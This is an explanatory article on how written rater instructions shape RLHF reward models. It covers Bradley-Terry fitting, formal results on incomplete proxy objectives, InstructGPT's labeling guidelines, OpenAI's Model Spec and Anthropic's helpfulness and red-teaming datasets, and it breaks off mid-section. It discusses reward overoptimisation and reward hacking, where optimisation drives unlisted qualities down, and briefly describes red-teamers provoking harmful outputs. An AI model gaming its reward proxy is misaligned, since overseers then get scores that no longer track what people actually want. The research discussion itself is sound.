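# How Rater Instructions Select the Qualities That Reward Models Learn

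## Rater instructions, reward models and the formal model of an incomplete list

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of its answers. Companies pay raters (many papers call them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers) to read two or more answers to the same prompt and record which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these records to score any answer. Further training then changes the language model so that its answers score higher.

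Written rater instructions tell raters what to judge in an answer, how to weigh one quality against another and how to record the result. An attribute is a quality that someone cares about, either in the answer itself or in the world it affects, such as accuracy, brevity or the reader's long-term interests. Attributes that the instructions name are listed, and the rest are unlisted, though people may care about them just as much. Nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good, so every set of instructions leaves something out. Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts long before AI researchers took it up, and both groups have built mathematical models of what happens to the things that a contract or an objective omits.

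### From a verdict to a trained model

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow users' requests, set the pattern for later work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the three steps of its training. First, about 40 contractors wrote answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine candidate answers for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference comparisons, each recording which of two answers a rater judged better. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these comparisons. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts without any human labels, and the reward model scored its answers.

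The middle step turns verdicts into numbers. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

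Suppose answer A has a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater prefers A. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. Fitting works in the opposite direction, from verdicts to scores. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap that makes this result most likely is ln(73/27), again about 1. In practice, the reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and training fits one scoring function to all the pairs together.

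Liu and colleagues also consider a simple case where the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on the difference in features between the winning and losing answers. A feature gets weight only if it differs within pairs and the difference correlates with the verdicts. If the two answers in every pair were equally polite, politeness would get no weight, however many comparisons were made.

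Training then raises the scores. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while a penalty holds the model near its starting point. The quantity to maximise is

average score − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

Here the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum of this expression, the odds of the model writing A rather than B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/τ). With τ at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7. A model that was equally likely to write A or B at the start would then write A rather than B about 88 times in 100, even though only 73 raters in 100 preferred A.

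Training optimises the reward model's score as a proxy for what people want. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a well-known curve from Gao and colleagues, who measured a language model's progress with both the reward model it trained on and a stronger "gold" reward model. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the training score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. This happens partly because training changes which answers the language model writes, so the reward model has to score kinds of answers that raters never compared.

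Some newer methods change these steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the chosen and rejected answers. Constitutional AI has a model, instead of a rater, compare answers using principles that people wrote, so people still decide which qualities count. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, points out that AI feedback can save annotation work but does not remove human choices.

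### Where the instructions act

The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer, and it learns from records of which answer raters preferred. Its inputs do not include the instructions, so the instructions can influence it only through the raters' verdicts. That influence can enter at several points.

One influence on raters' judgments is the wording of the question they answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites survey research in which tiny changes of wording shifted people's replies, and gives examples of how an instruction can change the rater's task. With "Which best fits company policy?", the rater judges on the company's behalf. With "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", the rater reports on public opinion. If the question is whether the system should be able to produce the output at all, the rater has something closer to a vote. The same person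 could honestly give three different verdicts on one answer, depending on the wording.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters who share the same values may still disagree because they interpret words such as "helpful" and "harmless" differently. It suggests splitting broad terms into narrower ones, so that raters judge whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written, where an older instruction might have asked about "high quality". This makes verdicts easier to interpret, but it also makes the list of qualities more definite, so an attribute that a rater might have counted under "high quality" can be left out if none of the narrower terms covers it.

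An order of priority determines what raters should do when attributes conflict, and it can have a large effect on the scores. In the earlier example, suppose that answer A is more helpful and answer B is more accurate. Under instructions that put helpfulness first, 73 of 100 raters choose A. If a new version puts accuracy first and only 40 choose A, the fitted gap becomes ln(40/60), about −0.4. With τ still at 0.5, training on the same two answers now cuts the odds of A by more than half, where before it multiplied them by about 7. OpenAI's raters worked under both kinds of rule. They put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models.

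Worked examples show raters how the designers judged particular cases. In an earlier OpenAI project, which Coyne cites, the researchers gave raters about 100 of their own comparisons along with the written instructions. Examples can convey preferences that the designers never put into words, so the attributes named in a document may not cover everything the designers pass on. Conversation can also convey these unstated preferences. Ouyang and colleagues answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and during the project they amended instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent.

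Before any of this, screening determines who gets to judge. Candidates for the InstructGPT work ranked several answers by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own, using 75 percent agreement as a soft cutoff. Candidates who weighed qualities differently from the researchers were less likely to be hired. Coyne calls this arrangement "extension", meaning that raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. If designers want raters to provide independent evidence or represent the public, the same screening works against that purpose because it excludes people who would have disagreed.

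How raters' judgments are recorded also matters. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which raters used an eight-point scale to mark how much better one answer was than the other. Because the scale had an even number of points, raters could not mark a tie. The reward model was then trained only on which answer was better, not on how strongly raters preferred it.

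*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions as one of several sources of variation in what raters prefer, along with culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design. Lambert adds that some biases, such as a liking for answers that flatter the user's views, tend to fall outside the criteria anyone would think to give raters. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much each influence matters at the leading companies. Buyers of preference data agree detailed instructions with their suppliers, covering many corner cases and priorities, but according to Lambert no open model as of 2026 has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. It is also not known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than other models.

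### A proxy that leaves attributes out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the problem of omission without raters or language models. In their model, a human can change the world only through a robot, their word for any AI agent. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about, and the human's utility rises with each number.

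The model represents limited resources with a function C that also increases in every attribute. Only states with C at or below zero are feasible, so once C reaches zero, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

The human cannot write all L attributes into the robot's objective, so the robot is given a proxy objective that depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. The proxy rises with each of these J attributes. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum, or indefinitely if it has no maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route the robot takes.

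They prove in Theorem 1 that if the state converges to some final point, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. Suppose an omitted attribute finished above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the process would not have ended at the supposed final point.

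The theorem holds even if the robot is not hostile and the list is well chosen. It does not show that the outcome is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If the omitted attributes matter little, or if their lower bounds are acceptable, the human may lose nothing when they fall to those bounds.

Their example of a content recommendation system shows how a loss can arise. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so they include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares may total at most 100.

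The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Let every lower bound be 0 and let the system start at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares total 90, which is feasible, and utility is 18. The robot maximises the sum of the first two attributes. One route that it could take is this:

| Revenue, engagement quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy (first two) | Utility (all four) |
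|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.68, 6.68, 2.32, 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot uses spare resources, and everyone gains. It then takes from diversity and well-being, which also helps for a while because giving up a little of something plentiful allows a larger increase in something scarce. Utility peaks at 20, the most the constraint allows, at (5, 5, 5, 5). The robot continues because the proxy can still rise. Utility ends at about 14.1, well below its starting value of 18, although the proxy has increased at every stage.

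Theorem 2 gives a condition under which such a loss is certain and can be made as large as one likes. For every level of utility, however low, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact, which for sets of this kind means that it includes its own edges and does not run off to infinity. The paper describes this loosely as a world that becomes either infeasible or undesirable when pushed too far in any direction. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any chosen level of utility, optimisation ends at or below that level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

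The condition fails, for example, when utility is the sum of two attributes, the sum can be at most 10, and either attribute can fall without limit. A robot built to increase only the first can raise it to 1,010 while the second drops to −1,000, and utility is still 10. A gain in one attribute always offsets an equal loss in the other, so the set of good states is unbounded and omitting an attribute need not reduce utility.

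Most things that people value do not trade off like that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resource that the increase uses up. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the compactness condition holds under some further assumptions about the two functions. In the numerical example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. Revenue at 3 is therefore twice as sensitive as diversity at 6, so the early trades raised utility. By the fourth row of the table, diversity is almost three times as sensitive as revenue. The lower bound of 0 limits the loss in this example, since Theorem 2 guarantees unlimited losses only for attributes that can fall much further.

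The paper's remedies follow from the same arithmetic. A robot that could hold every omitted attribute constant would do no harm, but it would have to protect many attributes that nobody has named. Alternatively, the human can revise the proxy as the world changes. Theorem 3 shows that this works near the current state if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and the robot doesn't waste resources. In the example, revenue and engagement quality were the right pair from the start until all four attributes were at 5. After that, the human should have changed the list or switched the robot off. The case for revision applies at least loosely to rater instructions, since the people who write them can change them between rounds of data collection.

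### From the formal model to raters

A later paper, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), reaches a less extreme result. It builds on the economists Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 finding that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones an employer can measure. In the 2026 model, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, but the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the designer's real goals, which it has absorbed to some degree. Only those absorbed goals lead it to put effort into a quality outside the evaluation, so that quality tends to get less effort than the designer would want but need not fall to its lower bound.

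Wang and Huang also allow for qualities that improve together. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, evaluating accuracy alone will also improve coherence. This reduces the neglect of unevaluated qualities, but eliminates it only for those that always improve along with something the evaluation covers. Good qualities often occur together in written answers, which is one reason not to apply Theorem 1 directly to language models.

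Their argument that a single overall score could not cover all the qualities is less convincing. They say that a single number gives the agent only one direction in which to improve, which leaves every other direction uncontrolled. But the designer's true objective in their model is also a single number, a weighted sum of all N qualities, and an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the designer wants. Combining the qualities into one score is therefore harmless by itself, and the outcome depends on which qualities affect the score and by how much.

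In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human chooses J attributes and the proxy depends only on those. Rater instructions look like such a choice. A few people at a company write them before the comparisons begin, naming some qualities and leaving out others, and the company hires raters who apply them as intended. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT researchers as saying that they were "aligning to our preferences", and one reason they gave was that they wrote the instructions.

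Yet a preference comparison usually records a single overall judgment of which answer is better, made after the rater has read both in full. A charming answer may win although no instruction mentions charm, which brings an unlisted attribute into the proxy. If the rater does not know the subject, an inaccurate answer may win even though accuracy heads the list, and accuracy then stays out of the proxy. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the gap between a proxy and its target as something to measure case by case, and the same caution applies to the gap between the written list and the qualities that a reward model learns to score. Do rater instructions determine the J attributes, or do they only influence raters' own choice of them?

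## The InstructGPT labeling instructions

The rater instructions for InstructGPT are a good place to start because OpenAI published a long excerpt from them and the models were widely used, becoming the default language models that the company offered to developers, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. The excerpt names three qualities, defines each with examples, and explains how to choose between answers when the qualities conflict. It has a large drawback as evidence about training, because raters used it to judge the finished models and had followed a different order of priority when they produced the data for the reward model.

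OpenAI had already used the method to summarise Reddit posts, in a project that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. Raters compared summaries by essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, giving more weight to the qualities earlier in the list. The trained models wrote summaries close to the limit of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) because raters preferred longer ones, even though concision was on the list.

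InstructGPT had to handle much more varied tasks. Nearly half of its prompts were requests for new text such as stories or advertisements, and the rest ranged from factual questions to chat and translation. Its labeling instructions therefore describe qualities that could apply to any of these tasks.

### The definitions and their examples

A rater first reads a user's task and several outputs meant to help with it. The user may have stated the task directly, implied it through examples, or written the start of a text for the model to continue.

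A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. The excerpt gives six examples, beginning with clear language. Raters should credit an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. If a request is too confusing to follow, asking for clarification and explaining the confusion counts as helpful. Long, rambling or repetitive answers are unhelpful. A helpful answer also allows for readers outside the United States, for whom "football" and "the president" may mean something else. The last example concerns invented context. When a user wants a polite reply to an email, the model should not add that the sender is busy now but free next weekend, but it may make up the circumstances when asked for an email to Socrates.

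Most of these examples depend on what the user wanted, which raters could only guess from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses may be wrong.

The instructions define a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead. A summary should not add details that are not in the original text. An output should not make clearly false claims about the world, such as that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. If a user asks why she went to jail, the model should reject the premise. The instructions give "It's not totally clear" as an example of a misleading reply.

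The researchers originally wanted to measure honesty, which would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. They could not read a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true, and they concede that their two measures capture only a small part of truthfulness.

The definition of harmless is the widest. It covers physical, psychological and social harm to people, damage to equipment, property or the environment, and harm to the institutions and resources that human wellbeing depends on. The four examples are much narrower, and none mentions the environment or institutions. Outputs should treat people with kindness and without bias, and avoid abusive or threatening language. They should not contain sexual or violent content unless the user asked for it, give bad real-world advice, or promote illegal activity.

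A rater applying the full definition would have to judge from a few paragraphs of text whether that text might one day damage an institution. OpenAI's raters struggled with a simpler version of that task. Early in the project they marked whether each output was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class or contained violence. Harm to the wider world stayed in the written definition, but raters had little chance of detecting it, so its inclusion may have had almost no effect on their verdicts.

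### Trade-offs, ties and the customer assistant

On most tasks, raters should rate the more truthful and harmless output above the more helpful one. They should reverse that choice only when all of these conditions hold:

- one output is much more helpful than the other;
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task does not belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

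In an invented example, a user asks how to repot a cactus. One answer gives complete, usable steps but makes a small mistake about where the plant grows wild. The other is a single correct sentence. A labeler should prefer the first answer because it is far more useful and the mistake hardly matters. If the user had asked about the dose of a medicine, the labeler should prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with a small error.

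The exception makes the list harder to apply than a simple ranking of qualities. The instructions give no thresholds for "much", "slightly" or "high stakes", so two careful raters could apply the same rule to the same pair of answers and prefer different ones.

A separate rule covers outputs that are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. The rater should give the lower rank to the output more likely to harm the end user, the person the task affects most in real life. If the task does not make clear which output that is, the rater should mark a tie. Raters could not see where a prompt came from or how the answer would be used, so they must often have been unable to tell.

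OpenAI discarded tied pairs before fitting the reward model. If raters used a similar rule when they labelled the training data, the cases where harm was hardest to judge had no effect on the reward model's scores.

For borderline cases, the excerpt has raters consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help with the task. This question calls for an overall judgment without naming any attribute, so a rater who imagines being the customer may count a warm tone or a tidy layout along with anything in the definitions. It could also conflict with the default rule, since a customer who wants help may well choose the more helpful answer. The excerpt ends with a note that the trade-offs are difficult and that raters should use their best judgment.

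Raters gave each output a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts, broke a constraint the user had set or gave harmful advice. Two of the questions were about whether the output expressed an opinion or a moral judgment, qualities that none of the definitions mentions. The raters then ranked all the outputs for the prompt. Only these rankings were used to train the reward model, so a quality on the form could influence the reward model's scores only if it also influenced the rankings.

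### A different order during training

Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because, they write, "this is what we really care about". Prioritizing those two in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Developers would probably want to adjust what a model refuses, since risks differ between applications, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. The researchers left these decisions to later work, and OpenAI's later safety labels covered refusals separately.

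The order of priority can affect a comparison only when one answer is better on one quality and worse on another. About 7 percent of the prompts in the reward model's training set involved sensitive content, so helpfulness and harmlessness may not have conflicted very often. Conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness were perhaps more common, since roughly 19 percent of the prompts were closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a given text, where an answer can seem complete and useful but include invented details.

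OpenAI amended the instructions during the project to clear up confusion, and also as the researchers changed the questions on the form and came to understand better what they wanted to measure. The published text is only an excerpt. In the checklist for the conference version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers explain that the full instructions "are very long".

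The excerpt omits at least one instruction that OpenAI gave its raters, which was to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. In the excerpt's Clinton example, a hedge counts as a fault. InstructGPT tended to hedge when a question had a fairly clear answer. When a user asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that the humility instruction was partly responsible for this unwanted habit, but they did not test that explanation. Raters may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may then have learned to score hedging highly.

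InstructGPT also had the opposite problem with false premises. When a user asked why it was important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories before noting that there was no hard scientific evidence for them. A rater following the Clinton example should have marked that answer down. The researchers attributed the problem to the training data, which contained few prompts with false premises. Pairs in which only one answer rejected a false premise must have been rare, so the reward model had little to learn from. Even if the training instructions included the Clinton example, it would not have been enough to teach the reward model to favor answers that reject false premises.

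### The people who applied the instructions

OpenAI screened candidates in four ways. It compared their rankings of answers with the researchers' own, using the soft 75 percent cutoff described earlier, and applied the same cutoff to their flagging of sensitive text. It defined sensitive text as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental material. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for an average score of about 6 out of 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could together cover many groups, but it could not legally hire on demographic criteria.

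The company hired its raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It kept the team small so the researchers could stay in close contact with the raters. The researchers' answers in the shared chat room also served as instructions, although they do not appear in the published text.

Nineteen raters replied to a voluntary survey, and all agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Yet raters who judged the same answers agreed only about 73 percent of the time. They could understand the instructions and still weigh the qualities differently. OpenAI usually had only one rater judge each comparison, so the data didn't capture most of these disagreements.

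The researchers also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers, without screening them or using them to produce training data. These raters agreed with each other about 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the original group, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also trained reward models on the verdicts of four-fifths of the original raters and tested how well the models predicted the verdicts of the remaining fifth. The predictions were right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the raters whose verdicts were used in training.

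Both tests suggest that the reward models learned more than the habits of individual raters, but neither can show how much of the raters' shared preferences came from the instructions. People who work for the same suppliers may have similar tastes anyway, and most people dislike an answer that ignores their question.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that aligning the model to their own preferences also aligned it to some extent to OpenAI's. They also list the influence of the raters, who were paid and were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. The data therefore reflected what those customers wanted to use a model for. A customer might want to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which is not necessarily good for those people. Raters who saw only a prompt and some answers could not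 take this into account.

The researchers call for more study of how different instructions and interfaces affect the data and the finished model. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the instructions.

### What the evaluations found

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Compared with GPT-3, the InstructGPT models were more likely to attempt the right task, respect explicit limits such as a maximum number of paragraphs, and use language suitable for a customer assistant.

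These verdicts reflect more than helpfulness, since the raters now had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. InstructGPT still won easily, even though it was trained on labels that put helpfulness first. Probably either most prompts raised no serious conflict between these qualities, or InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 on several of them at once.

Truthfulness also improved, although it had ranked below helpfulness in training. On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its outputs, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, are less impressive. According to the introduction to the March 2022 version of the paper, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The introduction to the conference version has only "more often", and the results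 sections of both versions describe the gains as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The improvement on closed-domain tasks makes sense even under instructions that put helpfulness first. A summary with invented details is a poor summary, so a rater could reject it without weighing truth against usefulness.

The results were weakest for harmlessness. OpenAI tested toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead models to produce offensive text. OpenAI wrote separate rater instructions for these evaluations and published them in full. Raters scored how toxic each continuation was and how plausibly it followed from the opening. If all the continuations were plausible, they had to rank the less toxic one higher, even when another was a little more plausible. When the prompt asked for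 a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, it had no advantage. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

InstructGPT showed no improvement on two tests of social bias. For most of the yes-or-no questions about harm, such as whether an output contained violence or denigrated a protected class, labelers answered "yes" too rarely for the researchers to find significant differences between models. The researchers thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually did what the user asked, even if this could cause harm in the real world.

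A model trained mainly to be helpful would probably follow requests for offensive text more effectively than its predecessor did. The toxicity results are consistent with the priority that training gave to helpfulness, but they do not prove that this priority caused them. Raters saw only a small share of sensitive prompts, and OpenAI had decided not to train refusals. Either factor could have produced a similar model even under different instructions.

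Some abilities that the published definitions don't mention got worse. After the first version of the training, the model scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers recovered much of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model was less effective, because it substantially lowered the reward score and never fully restored performance on the two reading tests that the researchers had used to tune the method.

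These losses resemble the neglect of omitted attributes in the formal model, although the abilities were only partly lost. OpenAI addressed the losses by adding a second term to the training objective rather than through the rater instructions, so raters did not need to know that translation mattered.

### Reuse by other projects

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the book on RLHF mentioned earlier, describes his *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) as partially derived from the public InstructGPT text. He asks raters to place two chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 8 according to which is more helpful, meaning which one the rater personally finds more useful.

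Lambert's instructions, which derive from OpenAI's, have a much shorter list of criteria and leave far more room for personal taste. They omit truthfulness and harmlessness as separate criteria, along with the rules for trading them off. Lambert does give accuracy some protection by asking raters to do light research on unfamiliar topics or skip the task. He also warns them about responses that promise to do something without doing it, or that turn into an unrequested conversation between an AI and a human. The main question is close to OpenAI's test for borderline cases, but it refers to a chatbot instead of a customer assistant and applies to every comparison.

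Similar wording appears in *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample from Mercor, a company that supplies human data for AI training. Its raters rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. This is closer to OpenAI's priority during training than to the order in the published excerpt. Mercor may have drawn on OpenAI's text, but similar wording alone doesn't prove it. One important difference is that Mercor's raters write the prompts themselves, so they know what the user wanted.

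### OpenAI's current guidance and the Model Spec

The Model Spec is now OpenAI's main public document on how its models should behave. When the company released the first draft in May 2024, it planned to use the document as guidelines for researchers and for the "AI trainers" who work on RLHF, and to explore how far models could learn from the text directly. According to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the draft combined documentation already in use at OpenAI with the company's research experience and newer work. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* adds that parts came from documents OpenAI had previously used for RLHF, although the company had not yet used the Spec itself in that form.

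The 2024 draft covered many more qualities than the InstructGPT excerpt. Its broad objectives were to assist developers and users, benefit humanity and reflect well on OpenAI. Below these, it listed rules on matters such as privacy and copyright, then default behaviours, including expressing uncertainty, being thorough but efficient, and not trying to change anyone's mind.

Under that last default, a rater could reach a different verdict than under the earlier definition of truthfulness. In one of the draft's examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the model has already explained the scientific consensus. The ideal reply leaves the user to their beliefs, and contradicting them again is worse. OpenAI recognised that this was debatable and asked for public comment.

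OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a different way of settling conflicts. InstructGPT's raters had to decide which quality mattered more. The Spec assigns a level of authority to each of its policies and to each instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. A user who asks the model to make fun of them can therefore override a default against abusive language, but nobody can override the hard rules on safety. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override.

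OpenAI uses the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. It wants the document to list every high-level policy that matters for evaluating a model, but accepts that written rules may never capture everything important about a model's behaviour. OpenAI also intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This commitment addresses a problem that the InstructGPT researchers raised in 2022.

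It is harder to tell how much of this reaches raters, and in what words. The 2026 account lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers among the people the Spec should help, but does not mention raters. OpenAI also says the Spec leaves out details of training and some internal policy distinctions. Raters may therefore be working from more specific instructions, as they did for InstructGPT.

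## Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness data

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters one list of qualities and rules for weighing them against each other. Anthropic spared raters most of that weighing by collecting two separate sets of comparisons, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For one set, raters asked a model for help and chose the better answer. For the other, they tried to make the model misbehave and chose the worse answer. Anthropic published the comparisons, and other researchers have since measured which features of an answer tended to win.

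### Two tasks and few definitions

Both tasks were chats. At each turn the interface showed two answers, the rater chose one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

In the helpfulness task, raters asked for things like advice, information or editing, and chose the answer that was "more helpful and honest". In the red-teaming task, they deliberately attacked the model to find its faults, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or trying to provoke an insult. They then chose the more harmful answer, and the other answer counted as the better one for training.

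Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, give two reasons for asking about harm this way round. Showing raters two answers gave them twice as many chances to see a harmful one, and each choice produced a labelled pair. The instructions told raters to get the AI to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", but left each rater to decide what counted as harmful, because Ganguli and colleagues thought harm too complex and subjective to define.

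Bai and colleagues were nearly as relaxed about helpfulness. They wanted to test training methods, not to settle how an assistant ought to behave. They thought human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They also hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. But when the researchers decided which raters to keep, about 20 people had produced roughly 80 percent of the data.

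Anthropic chose its raters by reading their conversations, on the theory that people who write well and raise interesting topics will also judge answers well. Unlike OpenAI, it did not select raters for agreeing with its own staff. When Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the raters only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

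That figure is hard to interpret. The researchers suspected that the sample was harder than the rest of the data, because their reward model also did worse on it. They had also tried having raters review each other's choices, and found that raters who discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the two answers were harder to tell apart. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from answers that were close in quality, and some from raters who understood "helpful" differently from Anthropic's staff.

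The data came in three parts, which differ in the models that wrote the answers:

| Part | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model that had learned to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with an early reward model picking the best of several answers, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
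| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Helpfulness comparisons outnumber red-teaming comparisons by 118,000 to 44,000. Helpfulness raters kept seeing better answers as the models improved, while nearly all the red-teaming comparisons involve answers from the first and weakest model.

### What the longer instructions added

Raters had some guidance on what counted as helpful. The helpfulness task linked to a page of expanded instructions, and Bai and colleagues published excerpts. Raters were supposed to use their overall judgment and ask whether an answer was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help. The assistant should help as a friend or an expert on the subject would. Empathy may be appropriate when a user describes a painful personal situation, but someone with a practical question probably wants a short answer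 without chatter.

The page also lists faults to look for. The most common are invented facts, websites and statistics. A model may also write as if it were a person who could look something up or ask a colleague. In one example, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. An answer of $317 is "terrible" because the model has no way to look up the price. It is good for the model to state that it can't search the internet, and better to also give a rough estimate and suggest a search engine.

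Raters were supposed to press a button near the middle of the scale when both answers were about equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues dropped all comparisons with the weakest level of preference, so many pairs of equally bad answers probably never reached the reward model. According to the page, the assistant should also politely refuse "highly inappropriate" requests, so harmlessness was a listed attribute in the helpfulness task as well.

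Anthropic's staff discussed difficult cases with about 30 regular raters every day on Slack. Partway through the project, they sent these raters further suggestions, such as asking nonsense questions like why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta. They also suggested that red-teamers treat factual errors, or at least confident ones, as harmful. Honesty was then part of both tasks, although only one of the two on-screen questions mentioned it.

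### Why each dataset taught the opposite lesson

To see how the two qualities interact, Bai and colleagues trained a series of reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of helpfulness data from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They tested how often each model gave the higher score to the right answer on new pairs of both kinds. The models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other.

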